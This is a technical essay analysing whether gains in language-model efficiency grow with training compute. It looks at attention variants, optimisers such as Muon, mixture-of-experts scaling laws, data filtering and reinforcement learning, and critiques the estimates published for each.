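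### Savings in memory and time

The team classifies multi-query attention as compute-dependent largely because of its benefits after training. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and multi-query attention shrinks that store by sharing one set among the heads. In the tests that introduced the method, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training time per token fell only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds. The memory saving matters more as models grow, but it does not reduce training FLOP.

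FlashAttention, a "compute-independent" change, gained with scale when measured in training time but not in FLOP. It performs essentially the same arithmetic as ordinary attention, so its gain in FLOP is about 1×. But it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller nanoGPT (a 1.3× speed-up) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one (1.5×).

Sanderson and colleagues use units inconsistently. They leave FlashAttention's speed-up out of its compute-equivalent gain, but their estimate of 4.8× to 7× for sparse attention relies on time per step. They get the lower figure by multiplying a twofold difference in parameters by the difference in time per step, which seems to count model size twice. Sparse attention's advantage also depends on the length of the text, because the compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the length, so a large model trained on short passages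 would benefit little.

If the stock of chips is fixed, a change that shortens training or lets the same chips serve more copies of a model is useful software progress even when it saves no FLOP. This progress is limited, because no training run can use more than 100% of a chip's peak speed. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected utilisation figures for large training runs: 30% in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, takes this to mean that much optimisation work only offsets the growing cost of communication between chips.

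### Do better architectures steepen the curve?

Evidence from speech as well as text suggests that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both at Amazon to predict the next frames of speech, using 23,000 hours of voice commands. Their best Transformers had a scaling exponent of 0.197 and their best LSTMs 0.167, with the same irreducible loss. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the Transformers to overtake them as models grew.

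With those exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 1.4, compared with about 1.9 in the text experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Unlike the single-layer text LSTMs, the speech LSTMs had several layers, normalisation and shortcut connections, and the team chose a suitable shape for each architecture. The Transformer's gain may therefore grow more slowly in speech because the LSTM baseline was stronger, though speech and text may simply differ. The speech study also used the same learning-rate schedule for both architectures. If that schedule worked poorly for large LSTMs, the study would overstate how quickly the Transformer's gain grows with compute.

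Two large studies of data scaling seem to contradict this result. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of data. Within each field, better architectures and optimisers lowered the error but did not change the exponent. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared three translation models with about 300 million parameters each. One was an encoder-decoder Transformer, one a decoder-only Transformer, and one a hybrid with an LSTM decoder. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three on datasets of up to 512 million sentence pairs.

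Neither study measured how loss falls with compute. Hestness and colleagues chose the best model for each amount of data, so an architecture could have needed more and more computation to match another's loss without any change in its data exponent. Their translation model was an LSTM with attention, so they did not compare LSTMs with Transformers, which is the comparison that matters most here.

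Bansal and colleagues held model size fixed, and their formula hides a widening gap:

L = α × (1/D + K)^0.285

Here D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, α sets the height of the curve, and K (written C in the paper) represents the model's limited capacity. The fitted values are α = 1.969 and K = 0.057 for the encoder-decoder Transformer, and α = 2.011 and K = 0.078 for the hybrid. The exponents are identical, but the hybrid's loss is about 3% higher than the Transformer's at one million sentence pairs and about 11% higher at 512 million. The gap grows because the hybrid runs out of capacity sooner, and the experiment cannot show how much extra compute a larger hybrid would need to close it. The hybrid kept a Transformer encoder, so the experiment did not test a pure LSTM. Bansal and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for very different classes of architecture.

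Ho and colleagues looked for changing exponents in their historical data. In one version of their model, algorithms could improve only through exponents that drifted over time. This version predicted held-out results about as poorly as versions with no algorithmic progress. When they also allowed ordinary progress, that progress accounted for most of the improvement. The fitted drift rates were about 0.001 to 0.01, and they judged the effect negligible.

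This test had little power to detect a change. In the formula, the exponent changes by the drift rate times the logarithm of the year. If that means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so it would take a drift rate of almost 5 to shift the exponent by 0.026, the difference between the LSTM and the Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If the formula instead counts years from a starting date, a rate of 0.01 shifts the exponent by about 0.02 over a decade, which is not negligible. Newer models in the data also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate a change in slope from a change in height.

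### Adding up the changes since 2018

Most innovations since 2018 modify the Transformer instead of replacing it. Byrnes estimates that together they amount to less than 10×, based on three rough factors. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for newer techniques they did not test. He counts long contexts and hardware-specific optimisation separately.

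As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a recent training recipe that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, roughly 600 times more. He suggests that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

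Commenters objected that the list is too short. One named more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the optimiser Muon, which the commenter estimated gives a gain of about 2×. A researcher on that project replied that their paper only covers innovations up to the first half of 2023. Another commenter suspected that the experiments were too small to show the full benefits. Byrnes accepted that the figures probably contain minor errors, and the commenter answered that the errors could easily be large. Recent studies that test the same change at several sizes can partly settle these disagreements.

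### Optimisers at several sizes

Unlike AdamW, Muon treats the update to a weight matrix as a whole and evens out its strength in different directions. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it, which suggests that developers still find it useful at scale. Researchers disagree about whether its advantage grows with scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study with speed-ups of about 1.4× over AdamW, another in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the FLOP in frontier-scale training, and a third in which the advantage shrank to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. *Muon* (2025), which tests the optimiser in models with a compressed form of attention, reports a saving of about half at every size, rising slightly in larger models.

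*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) predicts that Muon will fall behind AdamW as scale increases. Its fitted scaling laws imply that Muon will have a higher loss at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. If that amount is taken as 20 tokens per parameter, the formulas give a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The difference of about 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.005 and 0.003), so the prediction is effectively a tie. The fits also give Muon a higher irreducible loss (1.81 compared with 1.73), although that should depend on the text, not the optimiser. At much larger scales, this difference would count heavily against Muon.

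In the same paper's experiments, a different optimiser, Sophia, tended to do worse than AdamW at small compute and slightly better once the model or the dataset grew. The case against software-only acceleration requires this pattern, though Sophia's gain was small.

In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), the fits for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon look parallel, with exponents of about 0.05. At one target loss, AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. But when exponents are this low, small differences between them can change the gain considerably with scale. If AdamW's exponent were 0.050 and Muon's 0.052, which both round to 0.05, Muon's gain would grow by about 9% with each tenfold increase in compute and double over eight orders of magnitude. An experiment within a narrow range of sizes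 is unlikely to detect a difference that small.

Poor tuning can create an apparent gain or distort how a gain changes with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon that changes how strongly training shrinks the weights at each step. At small scale, about 90% of the variant's reported advantage disappeared when the standard method was tuned as carefully. The remainder grew from about 10% to 21% of the original gap over an eightfold range of active parameters, and the best settings for the two methods moved further apart. Some of the gain therefore does seem to grow with scale, but a researcher who tuned both methods only once, at small scale, would misjudge how they compare in larger models.

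### Attention and residual variants

Linear attention replaces the comparison between every pair of tokens with a running summary, so its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text. Researchers have long worried that it performs increasingly worse than standard attention as models grow. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found no sign of this in image models, where a modified linear attention and standard attention followed similar power laws. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) tested a recurrent reformulation of attention in language models of about 300 million and 2 billion parameters. The reformulation scaled like standard attention, though the team cut some runs short.

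*Complex KDA* (2026) tested Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and hybrids that combine recurrent and standard layers. Their advantage over the Transformer shrank when small models were trained on far more data than is efficient for their size. The fitted exponents did not clearly show this decline, so the gain seems to depend on the ratio of data to parameters as well as on total compute. The study had no runs at about ten times more compute, and its exponents shifted somewhat when the researchers used another study's irreducible loss.

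Researchers have also proposed new designs for residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) compares designs at five sizes from 70 million to 626 million parameters and fits a separate exponent for each design. The standard design needs 1.30 times as much FLOP as one new version to reach a loss of 3.00. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reports lower loss than three alternatives at all four sizes it tests, and an average gain of 1.58× over the standard design. The first figure describes a single loss and the second averages over sizes, so neither shows whether the gain grows with scale, but they do show that these gains are detectable in small models.

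### Why the curves might stay parallel

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose an explanation for the many nearly parallel curves. They argue that the exponents are fixed by general features of Transformers, such as how the model turns its scores into probabilities and how many similar layers average out each other's errors. When developers choose model shape and data well, the reducible loss falls in proportion to compute^(−1/6). Changes in architecture or data alter only the coefficient, which sets the height of the curve. A change that lowers the coefficient by 10% would be worth (1/0.9)⁶, or about 1.9×, as much compute at every budget. Losses from three published families of language models fit the theory well, though Liu and Gore present it as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

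The theory allows different kinds of architecture to have different exponents, so it does not conflict with the LSTM results. It holds only for large, well-trained models. The small Transformers of Gundlach and colleagues had an exponent of 0.093 instead of about 0.167, possibly because they were not large or well trained enough for the theory to apply. If so, a gain measured in very small models could still change with scale before leveling off, even if the theory is right about large ones.

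## Do mixture-of-experts models gain more at larger compute?

The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary Transformers probably grows with compute, but slowly, and estimates of it at the same budget differ by a factor of more than four. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at a constant 2×. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated about 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, estimated more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. Both of these papers found that the gain rises with compute, which led Forethought to object that the true figure is probably larger than 2× and depends strongly on scale.

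### How experts save compute

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through attention and then through a feed-forward layer, which holds most of the parameters and does most of the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that layer with many separate small networks, the experts, and a router that chooses among them:

1. The router multiplies the token's internal vector by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
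2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token while the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, usually weighted by the scores.

The model therefore has both total parameters, which include every expert, and active parameters, which process any given token. Ling-mini-beta, a test model that Tian's team built at Ant Group, has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so developers can add experts to make room for more specialised knowledge with almost no increase in FLOP.

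Smaller experts make better use of the same parameters. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of texts on three topics in three languages. A model that sends each token to one expert needs nine experts, one per combination, while a model that sends each token to two needs only six, three for topics and three for languages. Krajewski's team measures how small the experts are with the granularity G, the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. Doubling G splits every expert in two and sends each token to twice as many, so the number of active parameters stays the same.

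A router can also fail by sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others with little training data. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. When Tian and colleagues cut that penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the best design shifted towards fewer, larger experts.

The router's own arithmetic costs relatively more in small models. Krajewski and colleagues count the FLOP of a training run as

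F = (72 × d² + 14 × d × E × G) × D × n

where d is the width of the model, n the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and E the ratio of total to active parameters in the expert layers. The first term is the ordinary work of the network and grows with the square of the width. The second is routing and grows only in proportion to it. With E = 64 and G = 16, routing adds 78% to the bill at a width of 256 and 5% at a width of 4,096. In a test with about 7 million active parameters, G = 8 trained fastest by the clock, because at G = 16 the cost of routing outweighed the benefit. The best granularity in their fits rises from 8 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 64 at 6 × 10²⁴.

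### Savings in training and in use

The compute-equivalent gain covers only training. A mixture-of-experts model also saves compute when it generates text, because it computes with only its active parameters. If it reaches the same loss as a dense model trained on the same amount of text, it saves compute by the same ratio in training and in generation. The ratios differ when the models train on different amounts of text, and developers may accept a smaller training gain to get a model that needs less compute to run.

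Neither saving includes memory. Ling-mini-beta does about a seventh of the arithmetic per token of the dense model that Tian's team compared it with, but it has nearly three times as many parameters to store. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run more copies of such a model only if the chips had enough memory and could communicate fast enough.

### Where the constant 2× comes from

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models, because routing and load balancing are hard to get right at the scale of their experiments. They took their 2× figure from a few earlier comparisons. One, on image models, found slightly less than 2×, and another, at equal FLOP, found substantially less. A third reported larger gains but did not hold FLOP equal. They call 2× an upper estimate and acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might depend on compute. Their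 study stops in 2023 and does not cover those methods.

That is a fair reason to leave fine-grained experts out of a history of progress up to 2023, but a weaker reason to treat the gain as constant in projections, as they do when they extend their growth rates to 2028.

### A gain that shrank

The first large study of the question found the opposite of growth. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind with up to 512 experts per layer and three different kinds of router. Their formula is

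log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

where N is the number of active parameters and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when there are very many. The coefficient b is negative, so more experts lower the loss, but c is positive, so the benefit shrinks as the model grows.

The fitted coefficients imply that, with the best router and 128 experts, a model with 15 million active parameters matches a dense model about 8 times larger. At 1.3 billion active parameters, it matches one 3 to 4 times larger. Every model trained on the same text, so training compute falls by the same factors. Extrapolated to larger models, the formula predicts that experts stop helping at 937 billion active parameters with the best router and at about 85 billion with the other two routers.

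Every run used 130 billion tokens, regardless of model size. The smallest model therefore got about 8,700 tokens per active parameter, while a model with 1.3 billion active parameters got 100, so we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of fewer tokens per parameter. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs depend heavily on the number of tokens and expected longer training to raise them.

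Later researchers attributed the whole result to the fixed training length. An expert is trained only on the tokens the router sends it, so it learns more slowly than a layer trained on every token. Tian and colleagues found that at 10²⁰ FLOP the best mixture-of-experts model uses about a third less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on about 50% more text. Comparing the two on the same text therefore puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage.

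Krajewski and colleagues give much the same explanation, but their formula does not support it. At 130 billion training tokens, their published coefficients favour mixture-of-experts models at every size, and the gain grows from about 5× at 15 million active parameters to 11× at 1.3 billion. The two teams' results therefore conflict even for the same amount of training text. Under-training is still a plausible explanation, but neither of the later studies tested it by repeating the 2022 experiments with longer runs.

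### Two estimates that grow

Krajewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments with 3 million to 85 million active parameters and 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. The total parameters came to between 129 million and 3.7 billion. They fitted one formula to the models with experts and another to dense models:

Experts: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127

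Here N is the total number of parameters, excluding embeddings. In their mixture-of-experts models, N is about 43 times the number of active parameters. To find the gain, one chooses the N, D and G that give the lowest loss for a compute budget, then calculates how much compute the best dense model needs to reach that loss.

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters and modelled the gain directly. They used budgets of about 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each budget. Their formula is

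gain = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C + 0.0167 (log₂ G)² − 0.117 log₂ G)

where  is the share of experts active for each token plus 0.0163. Because  is less than 1, a more negative exponent means a larger gain, and the exponent becomes more negative as C grows. They define G differently, so an expert of a given size has half the granularity it has in the 2024 study.

The table applies both formulas at several budgets. Tian's recommended design activates 3.1% of the experts and has G = 12. The cautious design activates 7.8% and has G = 2.

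| Training compute (FLOP) | 2024 formula | 2025 formula, recommended design | 2025 formula, cautious design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 17× | 2.9× | 1.8× |
| 10²⁰ | 21× | 4.6× | 2.5× |
| 10²² | 25× | 7.2× | 3.6× |
| 10²⁵ | 32× | 15× | 6.2× |

The results agree with the reported 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7× at 10²². Krajewski's team reports more than 40× for budgets above 10²⁵ FLOP, but its published coefficients give 32× at 10²⁵. Rounding in the coefficients could explain much of the difference.

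The constant 2× is close to the cautious design's gain at small scale. It is therefore reasonable for a conventional model of modest size, but too low for the sparser designs developers have since adopted.

In both formulas, the gain from mixture-of-experts grows only slowly with compute. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26 in the recommended design and by about 1.09 in the 2024 formula. By comparison, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.9 in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Forethought's description of mixture-of-experts models as "strongly scale-dependent" is therefore too strong.

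### Why the estimates differ by a factor of four

Tian and colleagues attribute the gap between their gains and the earlier ones to expert size, sparsity and the tuning of training settings. But when their formula uses the 2024 study's expert size and sparsity, the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP rises from 4.6× to only about 5.5×, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

Tuning may explain some of the rest. Krajewski's team used the same peak learning rate and batch size in every run, which may have suited the mixture-of-experts models better than the dense ones. The formulas also include different variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) shows that the 2022 law has no term for the amount of text or the size of the experts, while the 2024 law includes both but does not treat total and active parameters separately.

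Extrapolation is a bigger problem for the 2024 estimate. By that estimate, a dense model would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the mixture-of-experts model is five times beyond the data and the dense model is 100 times beyond it. The runs also had at least 300 tokens per active parameter, whereas the formula predicts an optimum of about 30 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The figure of 40× at 10²⁵ FLOP is more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

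The irreducible loss in the 2024 formulas, 0.47, is also implausibly low. Gundlach and colleagues used the same corpus and tokenizer and set it at 1.9, and they cite a separate estimate of 1.87 for that corpus. The 2024 formula predicts a loss of about 2.0 at 10²² FLOP but about 1.45 at 10²⁵, which no model could reach if those estimates are right, so its predictions for large budgets deserve little weight.

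The 2025 estimate has stronger support. It extrapolates by a factor of about 30 to reach 10²² FLOP, and Tian's team tested the prediction. They trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for Ling-mini-beta and 4 × 10²² FLOP for the dense model. The two models finished with nearly the same loss, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model.

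The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower loss. In the introduction it is Ling-mini-beta, but in the results Ling-mini-beta almost catches up with the dense model, with a gap of about 0.01. If the dense model was ahead by that much, typical scaling laws imply a gain of about 6× instead of 7×. A single pair of models also can't show whether the gain grows with compute, because it tests only one budget. The evidence for growth comes from the smaller runs, which span about two and a half orders of magnitude of compute.

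The dense model learned faster early in that test, and Ling-mini-beta caught up only after long training. The result therefore depended on training length as well as model size, and a researcher who stopped both runs early would have preferred the dense model.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

People often cite two much larger models as evidence for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU hours, 11× as many, for Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Both were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reported that its model did as well or better on most benchmarks. The 2025 formula gives about 13× for the recommended design at DeepSeek-V3's compute, so the comparison appears to confirm the formula.

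The 11× difference in GPU hours reflects more than the use of experts. DeepSeek also used a compressed form of attention, did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and trained the model to predict more than one token ahead. The companies used different chips, data and post-training, and GPU hours also depend on how efficiently each company ran its hardware. The models were not required to reach the same loss on the same text, and benchmark scores after different post-training are a poor substitute. Some of the 11× surely comes from experts, but the comparison cannot show how much. It also covers only one scale, so it cannot show whether the gain grows with compute.

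### What changes in the account of past progress

Gundlach and colleagues reach a total of 3,360× for 2023. This includes 2.6× for scale-invariant changes, which appears to combine the 2× for mixture-of-experts with about 1.3× for everything else. Replacing the 2× with the value either formula gives at their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP raises the total considerably.

| Gain assumed for experts | Total gain by 2023 | Scale-dependent share, counting all of the experts' gain | Scale-dependent share, counting only its growth beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP |
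|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2× | 3,360× | – | 88% (no growth) |
| 7.4× (2025 formula) | about 12,000× | about 97% | about 86% |
| 25× (2024 formula) | about 42,000× | about 97% | about 71% |

The shares are fractions of the gain's logarithm. The third column counts the entire gain from experts as scale-dependent, as Gundlach and colleagues do for the Transformer, which raises the scale-dependent share to almost 100%. The last column counts the gain that experts already deliver at 10¹⁸ FLOP as scale-invariant, which lowers the share because most of the experts' advantage is available at small scale. A larger, growing gain from experts can therefore strengthen or weaken the claim that progress was scale-dependent, depending on how the gain at small scale is counted.

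The totals are hypothetical, since fine-grained experts came into use around 2024. Another reason to doubt the 25× is that it would push the total well past the 22,000× it is supposed to explain.

The revision matters more for the figure of 0% annual growth in the gain relative to a dense Transformer, because that figure assumes a constant 2×. If compute grows 4.1× a year, the gain instead grows by about 15% a year under the 2025 formula and 6% under the 2024 formula.

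Researchers with a fixed compute budget could still easily discover the gain from mixture-of-experts models. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, both formulas give the better designs a gain of almost 3× or more, which a careful test would detect. But in models only a few hundred units wide, routing can use up much of the compute that experts save, so a researcher who tested only at that size might well conclude that fine-grained experts are not worth using.

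## Do gains from data and post-training depend on scale?

Filtering web text for quality seems to help less as training compute grows relative to the supply of text, while reinforcement learning probably helps more as models grow. The evidence on both is thinner than on architectures. Gundlach and colleagues ran no dataset experiments, because loss on a given text isn't a fair way to rank models trained on different texts, and they did not study post-training.

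### The argument that progress is mostly data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large part of what forecasters call "algorithmic" progress is really better data. His main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it close to what benchmarks test. As further evidence, he notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from AI laboratories.

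He admits that his evidence is "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger. As a cleaner test, he proposes training old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

A year later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered selection from the whole web). Patel and Han trained models using combinations of recipe and corpus, at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

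| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Recipe only | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | about 15× |

Compounding the yearly rate gives 15×, only a third of the 44× obtained by multiplying the two separate gains. The gains therefore overlap, much as the architectural refinements did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. Patel and Han still describe the two as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The 88% comes from a grid at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and applies to scores, which need not rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

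Data still improves results much more than recipes do, at least on these tests, but the measurements are noisy. The Pile, a corpus that mixes in patents, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with English quiz questions. A corpus that a developer has filtered for educational web prose has an advantage on such questions. Patel and Han also think their experiment understates the gains from recipes, because a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP gains little from changes that keep very large runs stable.

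The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement with Gundlach and colleagues, who put the gain from data at no more than 3×. A commenter in an online debate about their paper objected that they measured loss on pretraining text, whereas better data may mainly improve performance on tasks. The same data could therefore show a small gain when measured by loss and a large one on benchmarks. It is harder to tell whether the larger gain reflects general ability or data that more closely resembles the tests.

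Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) worked at larger scale in *DataComp-LM*, filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to about 1% of its text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result came close to Llama 3 8B on a standard knowledge test with 6.6 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the DataComp-LM team claims a 10× gain for its own dataset, but that most older web datasets in the study are within 3× of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. So the choice among older datasets mattered only moderately, and much of the gain came from recent, stricter filtering. Dataset rankings from small models were similar to those at 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.885 for models of 400 million parameters and 0.919 for models of 1 billion.

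### Filtering pays less as compute grows

Filtering training data trades quantity for quality. A developer with little compute can train on only a fraction of the web, so it does best to choose the high-quality text. With enough compute, the developer runs out of that text and has to repeat it or add worse text.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) looked for the point at which filtering stops helping. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and compared raw samples with filtered copies. On the smallest sample they tried five filters. The loosest required a few common English words and kept 50% of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DataComp-LM pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained dense Transformers of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, with many passes over the same text, and measured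 average loss on three cleaner collections of text.

Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw sample than on four of the five filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to close the gap. With 330 million parameters or more, and enough training, models did better when trained on the raw sample than on any of the filtered versions. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so a long run had to repeat them hundreds of times.

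Larger models could benefit even from deliberately corrupted text. Mohri and colleagues added documents to the training data after shuffling their words into random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most mixtures of normal and shuffled text than without the shuffled text, perhaps because a shuffled document still shows which words occur together. The smallest model always did worse with the shuffled text.

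They then used larger samples to compare raw text with RefinedWeb, a medium-strictness filter that keeps 13% of the tokens. The table below gives the approximate crossing points for a model with 1 billion parameters. The last column is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Size of the raw sample | Passes before raw text wins | Training compute at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
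| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The sample grew 15-fold and the compute needed grew about 150-fold. Bigger models cross sooner, while an 80-million-parameter model did not cross on the largest sample.

For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text will beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less. They estimated the figure in two ways. One assumes four passes over the text, which at 10³⁰ FLOP implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes. Because the two methods give similar compute for models that differ tenfold in size, their agreement is weaker evidence for the prediction than it seems. The full pool is also 24,000 times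 larger than the biggest sample they tested.

If the estimate is roughly right, some filtering still helps at every budget now in use. The data left by the strictest filters may run out earlier. The DataComp-LM dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. Developers would then loosen their filters gradually as runs grow, long before dropping them altogether.

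*TBDFiltering* (2026) might seem to conflict with this, because its filter clearly improved Gemma 3 models of several sizes on eight tests. But both the filtered and the unfiltered models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen from a larger supply, and a filter should help in that situation.

Forethought describes filtering as a gain that shrinks as compute grows. More precisely, the gain depends on compute relative to the available text. With a fixed stock of chips, a field would keep the whole gain from filtering, but its gain from the Transformer would stop growing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, observed that automated researchers could test data improvements of this kind simply by training on different data. Such tests may overstate the benefit, because a small run never exhausts its text. Selection also has a limit, since most of the corpora in Patel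 and Han's study are selected from the same Common Crawl.

### Reinforcement learning needs some successes

Much recent progress has come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests. Each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for that problem:

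advantage = reward − average reward over all attempts at the problem

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If a model attempts each problem 16 times and every problem is equally hard for it, simple probability gives the share of problems with at least one success and one failure.

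| Chance of success per attempt | Share of problems that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | almost 100% |

A weak model therefore wastes nearly all of its reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then. Forethought says that with reinforcement learning, the performance of small models levels off at a much lower point than that of larger models trained for longer.

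This does not put a fixed minimum on model size, because the success rate also depends on pretraining and on the problems, and a small model can start with easier ones. Millidge attributes the recent success of reinforcement learning partly to data, since better pretraining made models good enough to earn some reward from the start. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier study, ProRL, in which a model of only 1.5 billion parameters gained enough from long reinforcement learning to rival larger models on some benchmarks. The largest GPT-2 was the same size. Better data might therefore raise a model's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work without making the model larger, which matters if the number of chips is fixed.

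### Recipes with different ceilings

The most systematic public study of reinforcement learning at scale is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and fitted this curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

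R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, R₀ is its share at the start, and A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total improvement, and B sets how steep the rise is.

Pretraining recipes in the same field seem to approach the same irreducible loss, but reinforcement learning recipes had different ceilings. Rearranging the formula gives the compute a recipe needs to reach a score R:

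C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

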